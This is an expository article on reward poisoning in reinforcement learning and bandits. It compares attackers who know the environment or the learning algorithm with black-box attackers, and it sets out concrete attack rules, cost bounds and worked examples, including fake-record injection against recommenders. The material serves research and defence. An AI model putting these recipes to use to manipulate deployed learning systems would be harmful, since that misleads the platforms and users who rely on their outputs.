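# Reward poisoning with and without inside knowledge: how much worse black-box attacks do than white-box attacks, and why

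## Reward poisoning and what an attacker can know

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the learner or the agent, takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards actions that have earned higher rewards. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards during training so that the learner ends up behaving as the attacker wants. Most of the early theory assumed that the attacker had considerable inside knowledge, such as the true rewards in every situation or the exact algorithm under attack. Real attackers may have neither. Does an attacker who knows nothing in advance do much worse than one who knows everything?

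*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller on a shopping site who posts fake purchases, reviews or comments to push a product up the rankings. The seller has only a vague idea of how the market behaves and does not know which ranking algorithm the site uses, so attacks that depend on such knowledge are out of reach. The researchers built an attack that does not need it, U2, and its attack cost was not much higher than that of the best informed attack they compared it with. How much this result shows depends on what "informed" means in that comparison, which requires some definitions.

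### The learner and its environment

The usual model of a learner's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the average reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ that give the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) describe a recommender system as an MDP in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. The user is the state, the recommended item is the action and the click is the reward, so an attacker who fakes a click or blocks a real one is poisoning rewards.

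A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The value function measures how much reward a policy brings in the long run from a given starting point:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau} r_{\tau}\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

This is the expected sum of all future rewards when the learner starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The action-value function does the same for a single choice:

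$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy, $\pi^*$, takes an action with the highest $Q^{\pi^*}$ in every state. The second term in the formula makes an attack harder, because an action with a low immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to high rewards later. An attacker who wants the learner to avoid that action has to outweigh all the rewards that follow it.

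Some papers do not discount rewards and instead divide the interaction into episodes of $H$ steps, with the learner starting afresh after each one. The value of a state is then the expected sum of the rewards in the rest of the episode.

At the outset the learner knows neither $R$ nor $P$, so it has to try things, including bad things. Regret is the running total of what this costs. For $T$ episodes, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

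$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{\pi^*}(s_t)-V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the state in which episode $t$ begins and $\pi_t$ is the policy that the learner follows in it. Each term is the reward that the learner can expect to miss in one episode by not following the best policy.

A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, though its total regret may grow forever. Such regret is called sublinear, or $o(T)$. The notation $O(\sqrt{T})$ means at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ once $T$ is large, and the tilde in $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Good algorithms for small MDPs achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Some papers count $T$ in steps and others in episodes; with episodes of fixed length, the two differ only by a constant factor. For learners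 with discounted rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues count clearly suboptimal actions instead of lost reward, and they note that sublinear regret keeps this count sublinear too.

The no-regret guarantee applies to whatever rewards the learner receives. If an attacker can make some other policy look best, the same guarantee that normally leads the learner to good behaviour will lead it to that policy instead, and a more efficient learner will get there sooner.

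### What the attacker changes, and what it costs

On each step the learner is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment produces a reward $r_t$, the attacker replaces it with $r'_t$, and the learner updates on $r'_t$ without seeing the original. The attacker has a target policy, $\pi^\dagger$, which prescribes a target action in each state. A deviation is a step on which the learner takes any other action.

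Reward poisoning happens during training and changes the policy itself. Test-time attacks only distort what a finished policy observes, for instance by altering a few pixels in a video game, so their effect ends when the attacker stops.

The simplest measure of attack cost is the total size of the changes:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|r_t-r'_t\right|$$

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, take this sum over every step of every episode and combine it with a test of success. They call an environment attackable, for a given target policy, if for any no-regret learner there is an attack that keeps the sum to $o(T)$ and makes the learner follow the target in all but $o(T)$ of the $T$ episodes. An attacker who had to alter every reward by a fixed amount, however small, would fail this test.

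Other researchers keep the books differently. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, put a ceiling on each individual change and then count only the rounds in which the learner's preferred actions disagree with the target. Sun and colleagues limit both how many training iterations the attacker may touch and how much may change within one. In the U2 paper, Rakhsha and colleagues charge for deviations as well as for changes, and average over all the steps of $L$ learners who train one after another for $T$ steps each:

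$$\text{Cost}(T,L)=\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\left|r^{(l)}_t-r'^{(l)}_t\right|+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[a^{(l)}_t\neq\pi^\dagger(s^{(l)}_t)\right]\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each deviation adds $\lambda$ to the total. Without such a penalty, an attacker could get zero, the best possible score, by doing nothing. If $\lambda$ is very large, the total depends mostly on how often the learner deviated and only slightly on how much the attacker tampered.

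Averaging matters even more than the extra charge, because the same attack can look large by its total cost and small by its cost per step. Rangi and colleagues calculated U2's total cost against learners with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ as $\tilde{O}(T\log L+L\sqrt{T})$, which is linear in $T$ for a fixed number of learners $L$. Dividing by the $LT$ steps gives $\log L/L+1/\sqrt{T}$, which vanishes as $L$ and $T$ both grow. For example, with 1,000 learners and the hidden constants set to 1, training each learner for 10,000 steps gives a total cost of about 169,000, or about 0.017 per step. If each trains for a million steps, the total rises to about 7.9 million, while the cost per step falls to about 0.008.

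The right description depends on who is using it. A seller who has to buy every fake purchase pays the total, while a platform that monitors the average distortion in its data measures something closer to the cost per step.

Theorems also differ in what the attacker may substitute for the true reward. Some allow any number. Others assume bounded rewards, meaning that the poisoned reward must stay within a fixed range such as 0 to 1, as a fake review must stay between one star and five. Zhang and colleagues instead cap the size of each change, but not the resulting reward. An attack cost computed under one of these rules may not hold under another.

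### Two kinds of inside knowledge

An attacker can have environment knowledge, learner knowledge, both or neither. Environment knowledge means knowing the true rewards and transition probabilities before the attack starts. Learner knowledge means knowing the learning algorithm or being able to read its internal state as it learns. A former engineer at the shopping site might know the ranking code well but have little idea how shoppers now behave, while a market-research firm might be in the opposite position.

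In work on attacks against neural networks generally, "white-box" and "black-box" refer to how much the attacker knows about the model, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning adds an environment that the attacker may or may not know, and authors have not agreed on which kind of knowledge the labels describe.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, assume an attacker who knows the true rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm or internal parameters. Rangi and colleagues classify that attack as white-box. Zhang and colleagues also call their attacker white-box, but theirs knows both the environment and the algorithm, and at every step reads the learner's Q-table, the stored estimates of $Q$ that the learner uses to pick actions. Sun and colleagues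 call an attacker who knows both the environment and the learner "omniscient" and keep "white-box" for one who knows only the learner. Liu and Lai (2021) use "white-box" most broadly, in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, which studies attackers that change actions instead of rewards. Their white-box attacker may know the MDP, the learner's algorithm, the learner's past policies, or all of these.

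| Environment | Learner | Labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | "White-box" for Zhang and colleagues; "omniscient" for Sun and colleagues |
| Known | Unknown | "White-box" for Rangi and colleagues |
| Unknown | Known | "White-box" for Sun and colleagues |
| Unknown | Unknown | "Black-box" |

So three of the four combinations are called white-box. The terminology for the bottom row is more settled. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) uses "black-box" to mean that both the dynamics and the algorithm are unknown. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) uses the term in much the same way for an attacker who can alter transitions as well as rewards.

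Some attacks are still hard to classify. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents one attack for each of two well-known algorithms for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. The attacker knows which algorithm is running but not the average rewards. Rangi and colleagues call this black-box, but under Sun and colleagues' scheme it would count as white-box. A stricter usage avoids this confusion by reserving "black-box" for attackers who start with neither kind of knowledge and specifying which kind each white-box attack relies on.

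The knowledge gap is the cost of a black-box attack minus, or divided by, the cost of the white-box attack it is compared with. The difference and the ratio can give different impressions. If one attack costs 1,000 in total over a million steps and another costs 10,000, the difference is only 0.009 per step, but the second attack still costs ten times as much.

Rakhsha and colleagues compare U2 with an attack that uses knowledge of the MDP but not of the learner's algorithm, and that works against any no-regret learner. They nevertheless introduce this benchmark as an attacker with full knowledge of both the MDP and the learner. The small gap they report therefore measures the effect of not knowing the environment. It does not measure how U2 would compare with an attacker who reads the Q-table and adapts to it, which can make an attack far faster.

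### What a black-box attacker still has

In the theoretical work, even a black-box attacker sees every state, action and true reward as it occurs. The attacker sits between the environment and the learner and can alter each reward before the learner receives it. Jun and colleagues argue that this position is realistic in large industrial systems, where one component chooses the action, another collects the reward, and a third uses the data to update the policy. An intruder between two of these components would have the access that the theory assumes without having seen the learning code.

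A black-box attacker also needs some prior knowledge. U2 takes as input the lists of states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and a bound on how noisy the rewards are. The black-box attack of Rangi and colleagues on unbounded rewards needs the noise level and an interval that contains every average reward. Both attacks also depend on the learner being competent. U2 requires a no-regret algorithm, though not any particular one, and the cost bound of Rangi and colleagues is for learners with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. These requirements are modest compared with full knowledge of an MDP, but in a system with millions of possible states, even the list of states might be hard to obtain.

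The seller with the fake reviews is much weaker than the black-box attacker in the theorems. The seller can add favourable signals for one product, but cannot see what the site showed to other shoppers or lower the reward recorded for a rival's genuine sale before the ranking algorithm counts it. The black-box results therefore fit an intruder in the data pipeline better than an outsider with many fake accounts.

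## The simplest case: bandits with unknown average rewards

A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state. Researchers call the actions arms, after slot machines, and say that the learner pulls them. Each of the $K$ arms has a fixed average reward $\mu_i$, which the learner observes only through random noise of typical size $\sigma$. Pulling an arm doesn't affect the rewards available later. Environment knowledge is therefore just a list of $K$ averages, and the target policy is a single target arm, with average $\mu_\dagger$.

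Bandits are also widely used commercially. A news site can treat its articles as arms and clicks as rewards, and Jun and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the recorded clicks so that readers from one political camp keep seeing the same articles. Bandits are also useful for comparing attackers because, for every combination of environment knowledge and learner knowledge, there is an attack whose total change to the rewards is known.

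### Lowering the rivals instead of raising the target

An attacker who knows the averages has an easy job. In what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack, the attacker waits until the learner pulls an arm other than the target, then subtracts that arm's lead over the target plus a small margin $m$:

$$r'_t=r_t-\max\left(\mu_{a_t}-\mu_\dagger+m,\;0\right)\quad\text{whenever } a_t\neq\dagger$$

When the learner pulls the target, the attacker does nothing.

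For example, a bandit has two arms with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker wants the second arm, the target, to look better than the first by a margin of 0.1. The attacker subtracts 0.6 from every reward of the first arm, so its average appears to be 0.3. The learner then faces what looks like an ordinary bandit whose best arm is the target, and its algorithm is effective at finding the best arm.

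When there are clear gaps between the arms, good bandit algorithms have regret of order $\log T$, lower than the $\sqrt{T}$ typical of MDPs. Each pull of an inferior arm adds at least a fixed amount to the regret, so the learner can pull inferior arms only about $\log T$ times. The attacker pays only on those pulls, which gives the oracle attack a total cost of order

$$\sum_{i\neq\dagger}\max(\mu_i-\mu_\dagger+m,\,0)\,\log T$$

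Suppose the learner tries the first arm 126 times in a million rounds, which is realistic for one standard algorithm when $\sigma=0.1$. The attacker then changes the rewards by a total of about 76. Over ten million rounds, the total rises to about 88.

The attacker could instead add 0.6 to every reward of the target, so that its average appears to be 1.0 against 0.9. The learner would end up on the same arm. But a successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, and the attacker has to add 0.6 each time. The total added therefore grows linearly with $T$, reaching about 600,000 over a million rounds and 6 million over ten million. For this reason, most later attacks leave the target's rewards unchanged and make the other arms look worse. This approach relies on the arms being separate. In linear bandits, arms share features, so changing one arm's rewards also shifts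 the learner's estimates of the others.

### Attacking without the averages

Real attackers would rarely know the averages, so they might try subtracting the same constant $A$ from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this works if and only if $A$ exceeds the largest gap in average reward between any arm and the target, which the attacker does not know. With $A=0.3$, the first arm in the example still seems to have an average reward of 0.6. The learner settles on that arm instead of the target, even though the attacker subtracts 0.3 in almost every round. A very large $A$ is safe but wasteful, since the attacker subtracts the full amount even from arms that barely beat the target.

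In their solution, the attacker learns the averages by watching. The first version is for a learner that uses $\epsilon$-greedy, which pulls a random arm with a small probability $\epsilon_t$ and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average so far. The attacker keeps a running average for each arm. The target's average is based on its true rewards, which the attacker leaves unaltered, while the other arms' averages are based on the poisoned rewards that the learner sees.

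The attacker also needs to know how far to trust the target's average, and for this uses a confidence width. After $N$ pulls of an arm it is

$$\beta(N)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\left(2\log N+\log\frac{K\pi^2}{3\delta}\right)}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the genuine running average of every arm stays within this distance of the true average in every round. For two arms, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the distance is 0.31 after one pull, 0.053 after a hundred and 0.007 after ten thousand.

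Whenever the learner pulls another arm $i$, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the poisoned average of that arm down to

$$\hat\mu_i\le\hat\mu_\dagger-2\beta(N_\dagger)$$

and subtracts nothing if the average is already that low. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the target's average is now one width too high and later falls to one width below the truth. Even then it stays above the rival's.

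Suppose the learner has pulled the target arm 100 times, with an average reward of 0.41. The ceiling on the other arm's average is then about 0.304. If four earlier pulls of that arm left a poisoned average of 0.28 and a fifth gives 0.92, the five rewards add up to 2.04. Under the ceiling, the total can be at most 1.52, so the attacker subtracts 0.52 from the fifth reward. Early attacks have to be much larger. After a single pull of the target with a reward of 0.4, the ceiling is about −0.22, so the attacker must turn a reward of 0.9 into a negative number.

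From then on the learner pulls another arm only when exploring at random. If the exploration probability falls in proportion to $1/t$, as is usual, this happens about $\log T$ times. With $\Delta_i=\max(\mu_i-\mu_\dagger,0)$ for the gaps, the attack cost is of order

$$\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\Big)\log T+\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$$

leaving out $\log\log T$ factors. The first term is essentially the oracle's cost. The second is the price of having to estimate the averages, and it grows more slowly, so over a long run ignorance of the averages adds almost nothing. In one simulation of 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the inferior target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The attacker needs to know that the learner is $\epsilon$-greedy but not how fast its exploration decays.

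### An attack that is cheaper than the oracle's

The second learner that Jun and colleagues attacked uses UCB, short for upper confidence bound. UCB does not explore at random. It pulls the arm with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where the second term is a bonus for arms that the learner has seldom tried. The bonus of a neglected arm creeps up with $t$, so a lower average is not enough to keep the learner away for good. The attacker therefore pushes each rival a further margin $m$ below the previous ceiling. This limits the learner to at most $2+9\sigma^2\log T/m^2$ pulls of each non-target arm.

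With $m$ about equal to $\sigma$, the total cost is of order $(\sum_i\Delta_i+\sigma K)\log T$, slightly higher than against $\epsilon$-greedy. But if the attacker knows the number of rounds in advance, a margin of about $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ reduces the cost to order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, and the part that depends on the gaps stops growing with $T$. For large $T$ this is less than the oracle's cost, which seems odd because the oracle knows the averages and this attacker has to estimate them.

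The two-armed example gives the answer. A larger margin makes each intervention more expensive, but the number of interventions falls with the square of the margin. For a million rounds, $\sigma=0.1$ and a gap of 0.5, and leaving estimation error aside, the bound gives:

| Margin | Pulls of the better arm | Reduction per pull | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 0.6 | 76 |
| 0.37 | 11 | 0.87 | 9.6 |
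| 1.1 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The oracle attack requires a larger total change to the rewards because its margin is fixed. In an appendix, Jun and colleagues show that an oracle who faces UCB, knows $T$ and tunes the margin accordingly can also reduce the total change to order $K\sqrt{\log T}$. So the advantage of the attack with the smaller total change comes from knowing the learner's algorithm and knowing $T$ in advance, while knowing the average rewards makes little difference.

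### How cheap an attack can be

Jun and colleagues left open whether the attacker needs to know $T$, and whether an attack could succeed with a smaller total change to the rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) settled both questions for UCB, up to $\log\log T$ factors.

Zuo's attack uses a margin that grows with each pull of the rival arm. After the $n$-th pull, the attacker pushes the poisoned average to $3\sigma e^n$ below the earlier ceiling. The UCB bonus is at most $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t}$, so the learner cannot return to the arm until $\sqrt{\log t}$ exceeds $e^n$. This takes at least about 1,600 rounds after the first pull and more than $10^{23}$ after the second. The learner therefore pulls each rival only about $\tfrac12\log\log T$ times, and the total change to the rewards is of order $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}+\sum_i\Delta_i$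 for every $T$ at once. In Zuo's simulations with a million rounds, a gap of 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the attack changed the rewards by a total of 2.4 on average, compared with 129.4 for the attack of Jun and colleagues.

No attacker can do much better. Zuo's lower bound is for two arms with a gap $\Delta$, and the proof looks at the last round in which the learner pulls the target. At that moment the target's index must be at least as high as the rival's. A successful attacker has made the learner pull the target most of the time, so its bonus is tiny, while the rival, with only $N$ pulls, still has a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$. The attacker must have cancelled both the gap and most of that bonus in an average over $N$ rewards, which takes a total of at least

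$$N\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{N\log t}$$

This is smallest at $N=1$, where it is about $\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. The theorem in the final version of the paper subtracts 1 from this figure. If the attacker spends less, then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm in more than 1/26 of the rounds.

This argument doesn't limit what the attacker knows, so the lower bound also applies to an attacker who knows every average reward and the value of $T$. Against UCB, knowing the environment can therefore improve the growth of the attack cost by at most a $\log\log T$ factor. Zuo interprets that factor as the result of not knowing $T$, and for a million rounds it is about 2.6. The constants are roughly 8 in the upper bound and 0.22 in the lower bound, so the theory establishes how the cost grows but only loosely bounds the actual amount.

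For $\epsilon$-greedy, Zuo proves a lower bound of order $\Delta\log T$ on the total change to the rewards, so the original attack was already essentially optimal. The learner explores at random however bad an arm looks, so a larger margin does not prevent this exploration. In an earlier version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), Zuo suggested that UCB might be easier to exploit than algorithms that use randomness. The final version adds Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible value for each arm, with less spread for arms it has tried more often, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An attack on it also requires a total change of only order $\sqrt{\log T}$, with a matching lower bound. Evidently the attacker has to change the rewards more when the learner's exploration ignores them, and not simply when the learner uses randomness.

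### When the learner is unknown as well

All the attacks on UCB and $\epsilon$-greedy so far rely on learner knowledge. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed this requirement too, which makes theirs a black-box attack in the strict sense. They call it ACE, for "adaptive attack by constant estimation". It is the oracle attack with a cautious estimate in place of the true gap. When the learner pulls a non-target arm $a$, the attacker subtracts

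$$\max\left(\hat\mu^0_a-\hat\mu^0_\dagger+\beta(N_a)+\beta(N_\dagger),\;0\right)$$

where $\hat\mu^0$ is the average of the genuine rewards, which the attacker sees before changing them. The formula involves no property of the learner's algorithm. The attacker needs the noise level, and the theorem requires a learner with regret of order $\log T$. Under these conditions the cost is at most of order

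$$\sum_{a\neq\dagger}\big(\Delta_a+4\beta(1)\big)\log T$$

Liu and Shroff describe ACE's extra attack cost over the oracle as a bounded additive term. This is a little generous, because the term also contains $\log T$, so the difference between the two bounds keeps growing while their ratio stays constant. In the two-armed example, $4\beta(1)$ is about 1.25, so the factor in front of $\log T$ is 1.75 for ACE and 0.6 for the oracle. The ratio is larger when the gaps are small compared with the noise, because most of the attack cost is then a safety allowance.

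Their simulations compare ACE with the attacks of Jun and colleagues over 100,000 rounds. ACE changed the rewards by slightly more in total against $\epsilon$-greedy and by much more against UCB. This is probably because the allowance in ACE shrinks as the estimates improve, so the rival looks only slightly worse than the target, and UCB keeps returning to arms that look nearly as good as the best one. An attacker who knew that the learner was UCB would leave a much wider margin.

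| Attack | Averages | Learner | Order of the attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, fixed margin $m$ | Known | Unknown | $\sum_i\max(\mu_i-\mu_\dagger+m,0)\log T$ |
| Oracle, margin tuned to $T$ | Known | UCB | $K\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Jun and colleagues | Unknown | $\epsilon$-greedy | $\sum_i\Delta_i\log T+\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Jun and colleagues, $T$ unknown | Unknown | UCB | $(\sum_i\Delta_i+\sigma K)\log T$ |
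| Jun and colleagues, $T$ known | Unknown | UCB | $\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Zuo, $T$ unknown | Unknown | UCB | $\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}+\sum_i\Delta_i$ |
| ACE | Unknown | Unknown | $\sum_i(\Delta_i+4\beta(1))\log T$ |

In the UCB rows, the attacker loses little by not knowing the average rewards and more by not knowing the learner. Even the larger loss is modest, because $\log T$ is only 3.7 times $\sqrt{\log T}$ at a million rounds.

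ACE assumes that the learner's regret stays logarithmic. Guarantees of logarithmic regret normally apply to arms with fixed averages, but under ACE the poisoned averages drift as the attacker's estimates improve, so a learner that does well on ordinary bandits may not meet this assumption. Adversarial bandit algorithms are designed for rewards that follow no fixed pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), by Ma and Zhou, proves that an attacker can steer any no-regret learner of this type to the target in all but $o(T)$ rounds, while changing the rewards by a total of only $o(T)$. This bound is weaker than $\log T$, but it covers changing rewards.

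Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm is immune to an attacker who sees each pull before changing the reward. Later defences are designed to limit the damage rather than prevent it entirely. For example, *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, presents learners whose regret bounds depend on the attacker's total budget.

### Fake reviews and stored logs

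Most of these attackers can change genuine rewards by any amount while the learner is running. The seller with fake reviews can do none of this. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add fake records to the learner's history, each with a reward inside the permitted range. It measures the size of the attack by the number of fake records, and also by the total distance between the fake rewards and the true averages.

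The attacker still leaves the target alone. Against UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has pulled a rival about $\log T$ times, then adds enough fake records with the lowest permitted reward to lower the rival's average below the target's by a margin. If a rival has 50 genuine ratings averaging 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowering that average to 0.2 takes 175 fake zeros. The fake records also count as pulls, so they shrink the rival's exploration bonus, and the learner does not return to it before round $T$. The attacker again needs on the order of $\log T$ fake records for each rival.

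The attack's success depended on when the fake records were added. In a test on ratings of ten films from the MovieLens dataset, with the least popular film as the target, the attack made UCB choose the target in 99.68% of a million rounds. When the same fake records were added at random times, the share was 0.02%. A version that adds at most ten records at a time, with pauses in between, worked as well as adding one large batch.

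The attacker can pull a rival's average below the target's only if the target's average is well above the lowest permitted reward. Lowering the same rival's average to 0.05 instead of 0.2 would take 850 fake zeros, and no number of zeros can take it below zero. The theorem therefore requires a fixed distance between the target's average and the lowest permitted reward. In the two-armed example with $\sigma=0.1$, the target's average of 0.4 would not satisfy this condition as stated, but the researchers show that a weaker one, checked at the moment of injection, is enough.

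Liu and Shroff had already considered an attacker with access only to stored data, in this case a log of the day's rewards from which the learner updates overnight. An attacker who knows the algorithm can find suitable changes by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software handles well. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 logged rounds, the changes amounted to less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for $\epsilon$-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. But the attacker aimed only to control the next pull, and the rewards could take any value.

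*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies a much harder task for the attacker. The attacker may add bounded fake records to the log before the learner goes live, but cannot interfere while the learner collects genuine rewards for the remaining rounds. The attacker knows the algorithm, the log and $T$, but not the averages. If the target's average is well above the bottom of the scale, nearly all the fake records still go to the rivals, and the number needed is of order $K\log T$.

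Near the bottom of the scale the principle fails. The rivals cannot look worse than the lowest permitted reward, and the target barely looks better than that, so the attacker has to raise the target. Suppose the attacker wants to keep its average a height $\rho$ above the bottom. Genuine low rewards will dilute the fake high ones over about $T$ rounds, so this takes about $T\rho/R$ fake records, where $R$ is the width of the reward range. Each rival also needs enough fake low rewards to push its exploration bonus below $\rho$, which takes about $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$. The total is

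$$\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}$$

At the best choice of $\rho$, the first term is exactly twice the second, so two thirds of the fake records promote the target. The total number of fake records is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that any attack on UCB that gets the target chosen in nearly every round with close to this minimum number of fake records must, with high probability, divide them in the same way.

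For two arms, $\sigma=0.1$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 20,000 fake records, about 13,500 of them top ratings for the target. That is far more than an attacker who can alter rewards freely needs, but still only 2% of the rounds. The researchers also tried the attack on MovieLens data, targeting *Glitter*, a film with 11 positive ratings out of 669. After going live, UCB recommended the film in every round.

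## The benchmark: the cheapest attack when the environment is known

In a bandit, an attacker who knows the average rewards subtracts from each rival arm's reward its lead over the target arm, plus a margin. In an MDP, the lead is harder to work out because an action's value includes the rewards that follow it. In 2020, Rakhsha and colleagues calculated how much an attacker has to subtract, and their attack later became the benchmark for U2. Their attacker knows the environment but not the learner, and assumes only that the learner is no-regret.

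Before training starts, the attacker chooses a penalty $\Delta(s,a)$ for every state and action. During training, the attacker subtracts it from each reward:

$$r'_t=r_t-\Delta(s_t,a_t)$$

The learner then behaves as if the environment's average rewards were $R-\Delta$. If the target policy is the best one under those rewards, the learner will find it.

A small example shows the whole calculation. The environment has two states, which are equally likely at every step, including the first, whatever the learner does. Both states offer the same two actions. The target action gives a reward of 0.4, and the other gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.5.

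### What the attacker has to solve

Comparing whole policies requires a single score for each. Let $\mu^\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that a learner following $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with early steps counting for more when there is discounting:

$$\mu^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad \rho^\pi=\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

From here on, $\mu$ stands for these shares, not for average rewards as in the bandit formulas. The score $\rho^\pi$ is a weighted average of the reward per step. In the example, $\mu^\pi$ is 0.5 for each state under every policy, the target policy scores 0.4, and the policy that always takes the better action scores 1.

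The attacker picks a margin $\epsilon$ and looks for the smallest penalties that put the target policy ahead by that margin:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{s,a}|\Delta(s,a)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\Delta^{\pi^\dagger}\ge\rho_\Delta^{\pi}+\epsilon\ \text{ for all }\pi\neq\pi^\dagger,\qquad \Delta(s,\pi^\dagger(s))=0\ \text{ for all }s$$

where $\rho_\Delta$ is the score under the poisoned rewards.

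Without the last condition, which forbids changing the rewards of target actions, the attacker could make smaller changes. With $\epsilon=0.05$ in the two-state example, it could raise the target action's reward by 0.35, to 0.75, and lower the other's by 0.35, to 0.65. This is half the penalty needed when the attacker can't change the target's reward, and a general lower bound that Rakhsha and colleagues prove shows that no smaller change would work. But, as in bandits, the attacker would then have to change the reward by 0.35 on every step, or 350,000 in total over a million steps.

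The other condition covers every policy, but Rakhsha and colleagues show that the attacker needs to check only the target policy's neighbours, which choose a different action from it in exactly one state. With 20 states and five actions, there are 80 neighbours, compared with about 95 trillion policies in total.

The argument relies on a standard identity for the difference between two policies' scores:

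$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger}-\rho^{\pi}=\sum_s\mu^{\pi}(s)\left(V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)-Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,\pi(s))\right)$$

The bracket is the loss from taking $\pi$'s action once in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. Weighting these losses by how often $\pi$ visits each state gives the full difference. If the target policy beats every neighbour, every non-target action carries a loss, so the target policy beats every other policy. If a policy differs from the target in several states, switching at least one of them back to the target action therefore improves its score. Repeating this step eventually produces a neighbour that scores at least as well as the original policy. That neighbour is already $\epsilon$ behind the target, so the original policy is at least $\epsilon$ behind as well.

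### The smallest penalty that works

Let $\pi^\dagger_{s,a}$ be the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target policy. The sum in the identity then has only one non-zero term:

$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger}-\rho^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}=\mu^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}(s)\left(V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)-Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)\right)$$

Adding the penalties changes very little in this equation. The transitions stay the same, so $\mu$ does too. $V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)$ also stays the same, because a learner that follows the target policy never meets a penalty. $Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)$ falls by exactly $\Delta(s,a)$, since the learner takes the penalised action once and then returns to the target policy. The target therefore leads this neighbour by at least $\epsilon$ when

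$$\mu^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}(s)\left(V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)-Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)\right)\ge\epsilon$$

Solving for the penalty gives the closed form for every non-target action:

$$\Delta^*(s,a)=\left[\,Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)-V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}(s)}\,\right]^+$$

The notation $[x]^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so an action that is already far enough behind needs no penalty.

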